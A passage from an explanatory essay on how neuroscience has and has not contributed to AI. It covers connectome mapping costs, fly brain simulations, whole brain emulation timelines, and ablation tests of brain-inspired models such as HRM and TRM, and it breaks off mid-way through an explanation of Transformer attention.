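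Markram also led the Human Brain Project at first. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter protesting its narrow aims and its management, and the project turned towards building shared tools. At a forum recorded in the National Academies' *The Bidirectionality of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Viktor Jirsa, one of the project's scientists, named EBRAINS, an online infrastructure for brain data, as its key outcome. He described mainly medical uses, such as computer models that predict where in a patient's brain seizures begin.

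SyNAPSE came closest to a product. DARPA wanted a machine with ten billion artificial neurons that would use about a kilowatt. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million, and it used only about 70 milliwatts because its units, like real neurons, sent signals only when they fired. But TrueNorth had no good learning method of its own. In 2016 IBM got accurate image recognition from it by training convolutional networks with backpropagation on ordinary computers and transferring the weights to the chip. IBM's next major chip, NorthPole, kept the memory close to the processing circuits, as in a brain, but no longer used all-or-none impulses. The programme therefore contributed to ways of running networks that engineers already had with less energy.

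MICrONS had the most explicit AI goal. Its teams recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, then sliced the same tissue and traced its wiring. The main papers appeared in 2025, nine years after the work began, and people are still correcting the wiring map.

### Cheap ideas and costly experiments

Ankit Patel, a neuroscientist at Baylor College of Medicine who worked on MICrONS, asked at the same forum why the project had not affected AI more. Patel distinguishes ideas from experiments in his slides, *Neuroscience → AI* (2023). (The slides are dated 2023, but the talk took place in March 2024.) An idea from neuroscience costs little to try, because a programmer can write it into a network and see whether the score improves. An experiment such as MICrONS costs millions, and Patel could not see that such experiments had helped anyone build a large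 language model.

His explanation is that building intelligence "doesn't seem to require a really deep understanding" of it. Engineers choose an architecture, an error measure, a training procedure and data, and can test each choice directly. He cited Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods given more computation eventually beat designs based on human insight. When an audience member asked whether new findings about brain dynamics were already informing AI, Patel replied that the specific wiring patterns found in brains rarely appear in AI. He suspected this was because machines don't face the same evolutionary and physical constraints.

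Patel had sat on grant panels and seen what he called "jaw-dropping claims" about the benefits to AI. He wanted reviewers to hold any costly experiment justified in that way to a much higher standard. But he admitted he had no proof that such experiments could not help. He made an exception for recording a brain area's responses to a huge range of stimuli, because researchers could use the responses to train AI systems, for example in vision.

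The strongest defence of the programmes is that it is too early to judge them. The first useful convolutional network came 30 years after the cat recordings, and the main MICrONS papers are a year old. But the agencies promised results for AI before the programmes ended.

Other speakers at the forum thought neuroscience could still contribute to AI. The philosopher Patricia Churchland suggested that AI could learn from how brains control movement. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, pointed to the built-in assumptions that evolution has given people, which may explain why they learn from so few examples. Patel agreed with her. Pavlick also objected to the idea that each field must give the other something in return. James DiCarlo, who studies vision, thinks much of the benefit has gone to neuroscience. Around 2013 his group found that networks tuned to recognise objects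 also predicted activity in the visual system better than models built from anatomy.

Patel's distinction between ideas and experiments is useful but incomplete, because somebody must do the experiment before anyone can borrow the idea. Fukushima could use the simple and complex cells without doing the experiments himself because Hubel and Wiesel had already spent years recording them. But Hubel and Wiesel could summarize their findings in a few sentences and a wiring diagram. The half a billion synapses in the MICrONS map are not yet an idea of that kind, and nobody has reduced the map to a rule that improves a widely used network.

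### The price of a neuron

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and use software to trace every cell from slice to slice. People then correct the tracing, mainly where the software has split one neuron into several or merged several into one.

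This proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, a physician who led a study of the field. At 25 minutes each, the 140,000 neurons of a fly's brain would take about 29 person-years of full-time work, close to the 33 that the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault gives for the first complete fly map. At 40 hours each, the mouse's 70 million neurons would take about 1.4 million person-years.

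The first connectome, of the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 and cost about $16,500 per neuron. The cost is now about $100 per neuron in small animals, but in rodents proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole brain for a billion dollars, researchers would need to cut the full cost to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

Between 1986 and 2024, the cost per neuron in small animals halved about every five years. At that rate, going from $1,000 to $10 would take 34 years, and reaching one cent would take 86. But the rate may have changed. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, an AI program that scores whether a traced neuron has a plausible shape. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, which equals more than thirty years of progress at the old rate. Two data points from different species are weak evidence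 of a trend, and proofreading is only part of the cost, but this jump is larger than any that neuroscience has produced in AI since 1943.

A 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7–21 billion and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. An 80-fold saving would cut the proofreading cost to roughly $90–260 million. Two other techniques could help. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue up to twenty times so that ordinary light microscopes can see its finest parts, and protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own colour. Schons estimates that a mouse connectome could now take about five years. He gives the cost as $100 million in one passage and the "low hundreds of millions" in another. He extrapolates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion.

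In September 2026, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and their partners published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes the map as seamless across the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord. The cord matters for simulation because it carries commands to the muscles. More laboratories may soon be able to make such maps. Davi Bock, whose group took 21 million images for an earlier fly map, is leading a project to spread the technology, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

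### What the fly simulations reproduce

Within days of the map's release, programmers connected it to the video games Doom and Super Mario 64, according to *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* (Tom's Hardware). One hobbyist gave the simulated fly a webcam for eyes and a small walking machine for legs. His page, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), reports that a consumer graphics card runs all 166,700 neurons about one and a half times faster than real time.

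Most of these programs treat a neuron as a leaky bucket. Incoming impulses raise its voltage, the voltage drains away between impulses, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. Suppose neuron A has ten synapses onto neuron B, each synapse adds 0.3 millivolts, and B fires at 7 millivolts above its resting level. One impulse from A adds 3 millivolts, so B fires only if about three arrive before much of the charge leaks away. The connectome supplies the number of synapses, but researchers have to measure or guess the voltage each synapse adds, the threshold and the speed of the leak.

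Philip Shiu and colleagues mostly set this problem aside in a simulation of the fly's brain published in 2024. They gave every neuron the same settings and multiplied every synapse count by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in a living fly. They also reproduced a grooming response. These results from such a crude model suggest that a fly's wiring determines a good deal of its behaviour.

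But the model was far from a complete fly. Schons points out that most of the simulated brain was silent during the feeding test, and that the model did not fly, court, sing or learn. The game demonstrations show even less. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that the fly that appears to play a rhythm game in the best-known video had been trained on a single track and barely used its eyes. In other demonstrations, the programmer attached a separate trained network to the connectome or used backpropagation to change the connectome itself. Mineault thinks the connectome is irrelevant in these cases.

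*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) reports an experiment that strengthens the same objection. John Tuthill, Bingni Brunton and two colleagues at the University of Washington connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They then used reinforcement learning to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one even though worms have no legs, so convincing movement in a simulated animal does not prove that its brain model is right.

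Researchers want to set the missing numbers from recordings of living brains, but few exist. Even in the worm, the best recordings cover only about half the neurons, for a few minutes, in an animal held still. In mice, microscopes can follow about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording the whole mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 700 times as much data. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google has recorded 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and scanned the same animal's brain. The team expected to finish the wiring map in 2026.

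Success with flies may not carry over to mammals, either. Mineault notes that one fly's brain is wired much like another's, while in the mammalian cortex learning determines much more of what a circuit does. The largest simulation so far, by a group at Fudan University in 2024, had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. Simulating five minutes took 14,000 graphics processors about ten hours. But the group had guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, and the scan was about a million times too coarse to show single cells.

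### Which part arrives last

A whole-brain emulation is a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour, and nobody has built one for any animal. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from imitation using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

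After a workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, that listed three requirements: scanning a brain finely enough, turning the scan into working models of its neurons, and having enough computing power to run them. The people building an emulation would need to know how each part of the brain affects its neighbours, but not how the whole produces intelligence. So this route could in principle lead to a machine with human abilities before anyone had a theory of how those abilities work.

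Sandberg and Bostrom argue that how suddenly human brain emulation would arrive depends on which requirement is met last. If computing power comes last, researchers will already be emulating small animals and will move on to larger ones as computers improve, so people will see human emulation coming. If the neuron models come last, the necessary scanners and computers will already exist, and whoever completes the models could move quickly from simple animals to complex ones with a small team and modest equipment. If scanning comes last, a problem with image resolution might be solved suddenly, but if the microscopes are merely slow, progress will depend on how many of them people are willing to buy.

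If the neuron models came late, they would also make many emulations possible at once. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the models arrive 20 years after the first computer able to run a human brain. The budget for running one emulation on that first computer would then pay for 2¹⁰, or 1,024. An emulation is a file, so a working one could be copied without further research, but it would also be easy to steal. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that publishing the technology openly would make it safer if computers can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't.

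Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) made a similar argument about AI in general, which Sandberg summarised in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If good software comes easily, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as the largest computers can run it, and there will be little spare hardware for copies. If the software needs rare insights, computers will continue to improve while researchers search, and the eventual advance will be late and sharp. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth advance. He proposed working harder on brain scanning so that emulation might arrive while computing power was still the limit. But he saw that the plan could backfire, because researchers might get stuck on the neuroscience while computers improved, leaving the same surplus of hardware.

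Sandberg later turned the argument into a computer model. In Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, he generated 100,000 possible futures and recorded which requirement came last in each. He then repeated the exercise with a different set of historical data on computing costs:

| Last to arrive | Main data | Alternative data | What people see beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
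| Computing power | 56% | 32% | Emulations of larger and larger animals |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Working models with few brains to run |
| Neuron models | 35% | 51% | Perhaps decades without obvious progress |

When computing power was the last requirement met, a million dollars initially bought at most one human emulation. Otherwise, it most often bought fewer than a thousand, but in extreme cases it bought billions. The median arrival date was 2064, assuming emulation is possible. Sandberg calls the model little more than a combination of his own guesses, and the large difference between the two columns supports that description.

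Developments since 2014 have made computing power less likely to be the last obstacle, at least if simple neurons are good enough. Hobbyists already have more than enough computing power to simulate a fly brain, and its wiring is fully mapped, so only the neuron models are missing. The worm's wiring was mapped by 1986, and its neuron models are still missing. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with very simple neurons would take about 20,000 graphics processors, which would spend most of their time moving data. If an accurate model must also track individual proteins, it would need vastly more computing power, which could again be the limit.

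However, the fully sudden scenario needs a scanned human brain, or at least the equipment to scan one quickly. The first human connectome would cost about a hundred billion dollars, making it one of the most expensive scientific projects in history, and it would be hard to hide. Schons also warns that methods often fail to transfer between species, so a neuron model that works in flies may need years of new measurements before it works in mice. A surprise therefore seems more likely with a small animal than with a person.

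Emulation research could still affect AI before anyone emulates a whole brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the research must be judged by its by-products, because partial emulations would give AI researchers dangerous capabilities first. One such by-product might be a learning algorithm that programmers could use without copying any brain. But ordinary AI could overtake emulation. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that most of the value of emulation lies in a narrow scenario where a worldwide halt to AI development gives the technology time to mature, and calls that scenario unlikely.

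### Warning signs

Large-scale scanning is the easiest sign to watch. The US National Institutes of Health has a programme to map about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to prepare for a whole one by 2033. In his model, Sandberg allowed about ten years, give or take ten, between the start of serious scanning work and a usable human scan. The budget and microscope orders for a human project would therefore probably give several years' notice, though it could be much less if the cost per neuron fell towards one cent.

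Progress on neuron models is harder to follow because, as Zanichelli and colleagues complain, the field has no standard test of success. A good candidate in the 2008 roadmap is to train an insect or a snail, scan its brain and check whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. Passing that test would show that researchers can read a memory from dead tissue, and no simulation of a fly's feeding comes close to showing that.

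Schons expects a convincing emulation of a brain with under a million neurons in three to eight years, of a mouse brain in the 2030s and of a human brain by the late 2040s. On that schedule, a fly or fish emulation would come roughly 15 years before a human one. But his error margin for the human date is 20 to 50 years, so the 15-year gap is a rough guide at best.

The warning would be shortest if researchers mapped mouse and human brains before learning to model neurons. A paper on emulating a fly might then be the last notice before much larger emulations, perhaps by only a year or two. The danger sign would be a growing number of mapped brains that nobody could run despite having powerful enough computers, as is already the case for flies and worms.

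## Brain-inspired models tested against plain ones, 2016 to 2026

While the large programmes mapped and simulated brain tissue, small teams at AI companies built single findings from neuroscience into working networks. Such borrowing takes few resources, as Patel pointed out, and it is also easy to test whether the borrowed part helps. Anyone with the code can remove that part and retrain the network, or train a plain network of equal size on the same data. Researchers ran only a few such tests on the models of 2017 and 2018, but they have run many on one model of 2025.

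### Elastic weight consolidation

A neural network that learns a second task usually forgets the first, because training overwrites weights that the first task used. Mice seem to protect what they have learned. In 2009 Guang Yang, Feng Pan and Wen-Biao Gan found that mice learning to balance on a turning rod grew new dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit, and that a small fraction of these lasted for months. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues used light to shrink the spines that had grown during such training, and the mice lost the skill.

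James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind drew on this research for elastic weight consolidation, which they posted online in December 2016 and published in 2017. Once a network has learned task A, the method makes each weight harder to change in proportion to its importance for A. While the network learns task B, training minimises this total:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. The number λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, estimates how much the network's answers on A would change if that weight moved. With λ = 1, moving a weight one unit from its old value adds 5 to the total if F = 10, but only 0.05 if F = 0.1. The network therefore learns B mostly by changing weights that A hardly uses.

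Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared this method with a plain penalty that held every weight equally firmly. The plain penalty preserved the old task but left the network too rigid to learn the new one, so measuring each weight's importance helped. In a harder test, one network learned ten Atari games in turn and kept much of its skill, though it did not play as well as ten separate networks. The formula came from statistics, as the DeepMind team derived it from Bayes's rule using an approximation that David MacKay had applied to neural networks in 1992.

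Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias later found a serious limit to elastic weight consolidation. They divided the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each and trained a network on the tasks in turn. When the network was given the task each test picture came from, elastic weight consolidation got 98.6% right, against 87.2% for ordinary training. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, both methods got about 20%, which is the score for recognizing only the last two digits. Methods that mixed imitations of earlier digits into the later training got more than 90%.

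*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of about seventy researchers who want AI to borrow more from neuroscience. It lists the inability to learn after deployment among the main gaps in current AI, and points out that further training still damages what a model already knows.

### CAPTCHAs and grid cells

In 2017 Dileep George and colleagues at the company Vicarious published the recursive cortical network, which read CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated visitors. They based it on several findings about the visual cortex. Sideways connections between its cells link neighbouring pieces of a contour, it handles outlines and surfaces partly separately, and its higher areas send signals back to lower ones. So the network built each letter from linked contour fragments, and after guessing a letter, it worked back down to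 decide which marks belonged to it.

Vicarious's Recursive Cortical Network solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs and about 57% of Yahoo's and PayPal's. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA scheme broken if a program can solve 1% of them. A convolutional network did better on reCAPTCHA, at about 90%, but by Vicarious's count it needed about 50,000 times as much training data. The convolutional network's accuracy also fell to 7% when the Vicarious team spaced the letters 25% further apart.

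The recursive cortical network had an advantage in learning from few examples, but engineers soon found another way to manage with little real data. In 2018 Guixin Ye and colleagues wrote a program that produced imitation CAPTCHAs, trained a convolutional network on those, and then adjusted it with only 500 real ones per scheme. The trained network broke schemes from Google, Microsoft and other large websites. The recursive cortical network did not become a standard tool for vision.

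Grid cells led to a longer argument. In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group in Norway reported cells in rats that each fire when the animal reaches any of a set of places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Theorists suspected that these cells help an animal track its position as it moves. In 2018 Andrea Banino, Caswell Barry and colleagues at DeepMind and University College London trained a network to track position from speed and direction. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like activity patterns.

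An agent that used the trained network learned to find goals in simulated mazes. It outperformed an expert human player and several agents without grid-like units, and it took shortcuts when doors opened. Silencing the most grid-like units reduced its performance more than silencing other units.

In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Most learned the task, but few developed grids, and those that did usually needed the designers to choose training targets of a particular shape in advance. Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied that their theory had already predicted which targets would produce grids. Networks without grids could also track position, which is the more important result for machine capability. Silencing units in a trained network shows that it relies on them, but a network trained without those units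 might have learned another method.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The best-tested brain-inspired design of recent years is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM. Wang, Li and colleagues described it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (June 2025). Most of them worked at Sapient Intelligence, a small company in Singapore. They tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every square right. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

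Wang and colleagues cited evidence that higher areas of the cortex process information over longer periods than lower ones, that slow and fast brain rhythms coexist, and that feedback connections let the brain refine its first impressions. HRM has two modules, each a small Transformer. The fast module L updates its state z_L at every step, using the puzzle x and the state of the slow module H. The slow module updates its state z_H only once every T steps:

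z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)  at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)  at every T-th step

With T = 2 and two cycles, the order of updates is L, L, H, L, L, H. HRM then reads an answer from the slow state. An outer loop feeds both states back in and runs the whole pass up to 16 times, for a maximum of 96 updates. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights after every pass. The link to biology is loose, and Wang and colleagues note that the modules do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

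HRM had only 27 million parameters and learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples, which the team multiplied by rotating, recolouring or otherwise altering most of them. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 34.5%. A plain Transformer of the same size scored 21%. HRM also solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus and about 75% of a set of large mazes, while the plain Transformer and the language models in the comparison solved none. (Ordinary search programs handle such Sudokus easily, and Wang and colleagues used one to grade the difficulty.)

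Wang and colleagues also compared the trained HRM with mouse cortex, using the participation ratio. This estimates how many independent directions activity varies in, so activity spread evenly over ten directions has a ratio of 10. Before training, the ratio was about 41 for both modules. After training, it was about 90 for the slow, higher-level module and 30 for the fast one. In mice, the ratio is also higher in higher cortical areas. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this resemblance is only a correlation and does not show that the hierarchy makes HRM work.

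### What the ARC Prize team removed

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, set out to check the result. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at a cost of $1.48 each, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The team considered the first figure impressive for such a small model and the second no meaningful progress. It then changed one part of the system at a time and measured the score on the public puzzles, where the full system got 41%:

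| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A plain Transformer of equal size replaces the two modules | About 5 points lower |
| The outer loop runs twice instead of once | 13 points higher |
| The outer loop runs eight times instead of once | Score doubles |
| The system trains only on puzzles from the evaluation set | 31% instead of 41% |
| 30 altered versions of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | About 4% below the maximum |

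The two timescales that gave the model its name contributed little. The five-point gain may overstate their value, because HRM used more computation than the plain Transformer in that comparison, which nobody had tuned for the task. The plain Transformer in the HRM paper scored only 21% because it lacked both the outer loop and the two modules.

Wang and colleagues also justified the outer loop biologically. They compared its repeated corrections to brain oscillations that regulate when learning takes place, and its learned decision to stop to people's switching between quick and deliberate thought. But as ARC Prize points out, the Universal Transformer, which engineers published in 2018, had already combined a looped Transformer with learned stopping. The most useful part of HRM was therefore available without any further help from neuroscience.

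The tests also cast doubt on how broadly HRM had learned to reason. When it answers a puzzle, HRM is given a code number for the puzzle instead of the example pairs. It has to learn during training what transformation the number stands for so, unlike a person, it needs training on an unfamiliar puzzle's examples before it can try the puzzle.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed HRM's slow module and doubled the size of its fast one. The resulting model performed as well as HRM or slightly better, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Tomaso Poggio had helped create HMAX, the model of the visual cortex behind the Hminmax entry in the 2010 ImageNet contest, so he was not opposed to borrowing ideas from the brain.

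Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested the published HRM without retraining it. On Sudoku, networks that refined their answers over 16 steps did far better than those that did not, but a looped Transformer with a single state solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. Rodrigues and Kang also altered each module's state during a run and found that the slow state held most of the developing solution in Sudoku, while the fast state held most of the unfinished path in mazes. So the two modules don't have the fixed roles of planner and worker expected from the brain analogy.

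### A smaller model without the biology

In *Less is More* (October 2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's Montreal laboratory, presented the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). She argued that the biological reasoning in the HRM paper made it hard to tell which parts were useful. She reinterpreted the slow state as the current answer and the fast state as working notes. This explains the two states without referring to the cortex, since the network needs to remember both its last answer and how it got there.

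TRM uses one two-layer network for both jobs. On the hard Sudokus it got 87.4% right, and she tested several variants:

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |
| TRM with one state | 71.9% |
| TRM with HRM's shortcut for backpropagation | 56.5% |

The most informative comparison, in the last row, is between two ways of training a repeated network. Full backpropagation has to store every intermediate state, which Wang and colleagues considered implausible for a brain and demanding of a computer's memory. HRM therefore sent the error back through only the final update of each module, while TRM sent it back through a whole cycle of seven updates. On Sudoku, at least, TRM scored about 31 points lower with the more brain-like method, which left it barely ahead of HRM.

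By late 2026 several teams had improved on these scores:

| Model | Date | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer, no outer loop | June 2025 | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | June 2025 | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | October 2025 | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | September 2026 | 13.6 million | 59.5% | 11.7% |
| Glass and colleagues | November 2026 | About 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |

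The figures above are for public puzzles with two attempts allowed per puzzle, and the teams trained their models for different lengths of time. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a looped Transformer that reached 53.8% and 16.0% with a single attempt.

Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) tested the hierarchy again in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, comparing separate fast and slow modules with a single shared module while keeping the total number of parameters equal. The separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life simulation, while the shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Most of the team's gains came from training methods, such as limiting how much the state can change in one update and processing more examples at once.

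None of these models came close to the best overall score. In December 2024, six months before HRM appeared, an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, though at a far higher cost per puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24.03% using artificial training puzzles and further training at test time, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). An online book, *ARC-AGI and Small Models*, puts the leading language models at 70–80%. HRM was a jump only among very small models trained from scratch, where it roughly doubled the score, and later work credits most of that gain to repetition.

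### Do several timescales help?

It would be wrong to conclude that the idea of timescales was worthless. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, reduced TRM to a single state and a single loop, but let different parts of the state change at different speeds. After each update, every number s in the state moves part of the way towards the network's latest output o:

s ← (1 − a)·s + a·o

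If a = 1, the new output replaces the old value. If a = 1/49, the value changes slowly and averages over roughly the last 49 updates. Glass and colleagues spread the values of a between these extremes and read the answer only from the slower half.

Their model solved 91.2% of the hard Sudokus at the end of training. It solved 81.9% with one speed for the whole state and 55.0% with no averaging at all, so having a range of speeds added about nine points. Glass and colleagues think the slow part works by stopping the network from memorising its training puzzles. They also point out that engineers have long built networks with several timescales, such as the Clockwork RNN of 2014, whose groups of units update at different intervals.

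*Harmonic* (2026) reports a similar test on a language model that combines two ideas from neuroscience. Its three levels work at different timescales, and each passes its prediction errors to the next, as in predictive coding. Here are the results on a standard collection of Wikipedia text, where a lower number means better predictions:

| Model | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Harmonic | 8.178 |
| Harmonic with the same timescales at all three levels | 8.679 |
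| Mamba, an existing design of equal size | 8.290 |

Replacing the prediction errors with ordinary signals changed the result by at most 0.022 bits, which is within the noise. Removing the brain-inspired timescales worsened it by 0.501 bits, but the full model beat Mamba by only 0.112 bits. The ablation alone would therefore have made the timescales look more than four times as valuable as the comparison with Mamba does. Ablations can overstate a part's value because designers fit the rest of the system around it, so removing it can leave something worse than a plain model that never had it.

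The strongest evidence for HRM's design comes from its makers. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) spent about $1,500 training a billion-parameter language model that works on two timescales. They report results close to those of open models that used 96 to 432 times as much computation. But they also changed the training method. They used only questions paired with answers, many of them written by larger models, and trained the model to predict only the answers.

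A series of tests with equal training computation separated the effects of two changes in training from the effect of the HRM architecture. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, an ordinary Transformer scored 40.6%. Training it to predict only the answers raised the score to 47.7%, and also letting it read each question in both directions raised it to 53.2%. Switching to HRM then raised it to 60.7%. On school mathematics problems, the two training changes added about 27 points and the architecture about nine. A good part of the architecture's gain may come from looping alone. On a reading test called DROP, the Transformer scored 75.3%, a looped design without HRM's two timescales scored 79.9%, and HRM scored 82.2%.

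So the architecture does seem to help, and this is the best evidence that using two timescales helps with language. HRM also did better than TRM in the same tests, where TRM became unstable at a billion parameters. But HRM-Text does about four times as much computation per word as a model of the same size without loops, and its developers have not tested it above a billion parameters.

*Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, pursues a related idea. It compares the brain's different rhythms to the different speeds at which parts of a network can learn. The team built a language model called Hope, in which some weights change often and others rarely. Hope did slightly better than Titans, an earlier Google design, and clearly better than a Transformer of equal size, but as with HRM-Text, the developers ran these comparisons themselves.

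### Spikes and energy

The most obvious advantage of brains is their low energy use, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Spiking networks imitate real neurons by sending brief pulses instead of continuous numbers, so a chip such as TrueNorth can skip every unit that has nothing to send. Several teams have since tried spiking networks on language.

In September 2025 researchers led by Guoqi Li at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, with versions of 7 and 76 billion parameters. They converted an existing Alibaba model, Qwen2.5, and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens, or pieces of words. They reported that the smaller version performed about as well as comparable open models and began answering a four-million-token prompt more than 100 times faster than an ordinary Transformer. The speedup came from a less computationally demanding form of attention, the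 mechanism that relates words to one another, and not from the spikes. The team calculated the energy saving rather than measuring it, because they ran the model on conventional processors, which do not save energy by skipping silent units.

Plain networks can also save energy by using numbers with fewer digits. Zhanglu Yan, Zhenyu Bai and Weng-Fai Wong compared spiking networks with plain ones of equal precision, including the energy needed to move data around the chip. They calculated that a spiking network running for five to ten time steps used less energy only if fewer than 6.4% of its units fired at each step. About 31% of SpikingBrain's signals were active, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

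The measured benefit is smaller. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with 370 million parameters on Intel's Loihi 2, a chip that also skips silent units. It produced words up to three times as fast as Transformers on a small Nvidia processor and used about half the energy. Their model also avoided most multiplications, so the gains did not come from the brain-like chip alone. Even advocates have doubts about copying the all-or-none impulse. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a longer report on the same workshop, devotes a section to whether binary spikes still make sense.

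### Learning from few examples

Learning from small datasets is the other area where brain-inspired designs have done well. But biology doesn't explain HRM's success, since TRM, which isn't modelled on the brain, did better with the same 1,000 Sudokus and a fifth of the parameters. The advantage comes from applying the same few weights repeatedly, perhaps because this leaves a network less room to memorise. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects this but has no theory to explain it.

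The Thousand Brains Project is a nonprofit that grew out of Numenta, Jeff Hawkins's company. Hawkins, an inventor and brain theorist, proposes that each small column of the cortex learns complete models of objects. In 2025 Niels Leadholm, Viviane Clay and colleagues tested the project's program, Monty, on 77 simulated household objects. Monty moves a small sensor across an object and records what it detects at each position, much as a person might explore a cup with one finger. It learned from a few views of each object and used a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a vision transformer. It can also learn a new object without forgetting the old ones, because it stores each as a separate model.

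However, the project ran these tests itself, using isolated objects in a simulator, and gave Monty exact measurements of depth and surface shape. Nobody has shown that Monty can compete on ordinary photographs. Its faster learning is plausible and worth testing independently, but so far the tests cover a much easier problem than the one AlexNet solved in 2012.

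## Transformers and scaling, 2017 to 2026

HRM, Hope and most other brain-inspired models of recent years had to compete with the Transformer, a plain design that a team at Google introduced in 2017. Many of them also contain a Transformer. Its history is a test of scaling, the other route to large advances.

### How attention works

Before 2017 most networks for text were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a running state, which is a list of numbers, after each word. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the network needs the state after the ninth word before it can compute the state after the tenth, so extra processors don't help it read a long text faster. Information from the first word also has to survive every later update.

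Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, did away with the running state. Their network compares every word directly with every other. For each word it computes three lists of numbers, using learned weights: a query, which represents what the word needs from its neighbours; a key, which represents what it can offer them; and a value, which holds the information it passes on. The network combines them like this:

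Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

QKᵀ contains the score for each query-key pair, and d is the number of entries in each list. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose the network is processing "bank" in the phrase "the river bank", and the query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 0). To get a score, the program multiplies the query by a key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Since d = 4, it then divides by 2. In this example the first entry of each value stands for water and the second for money.

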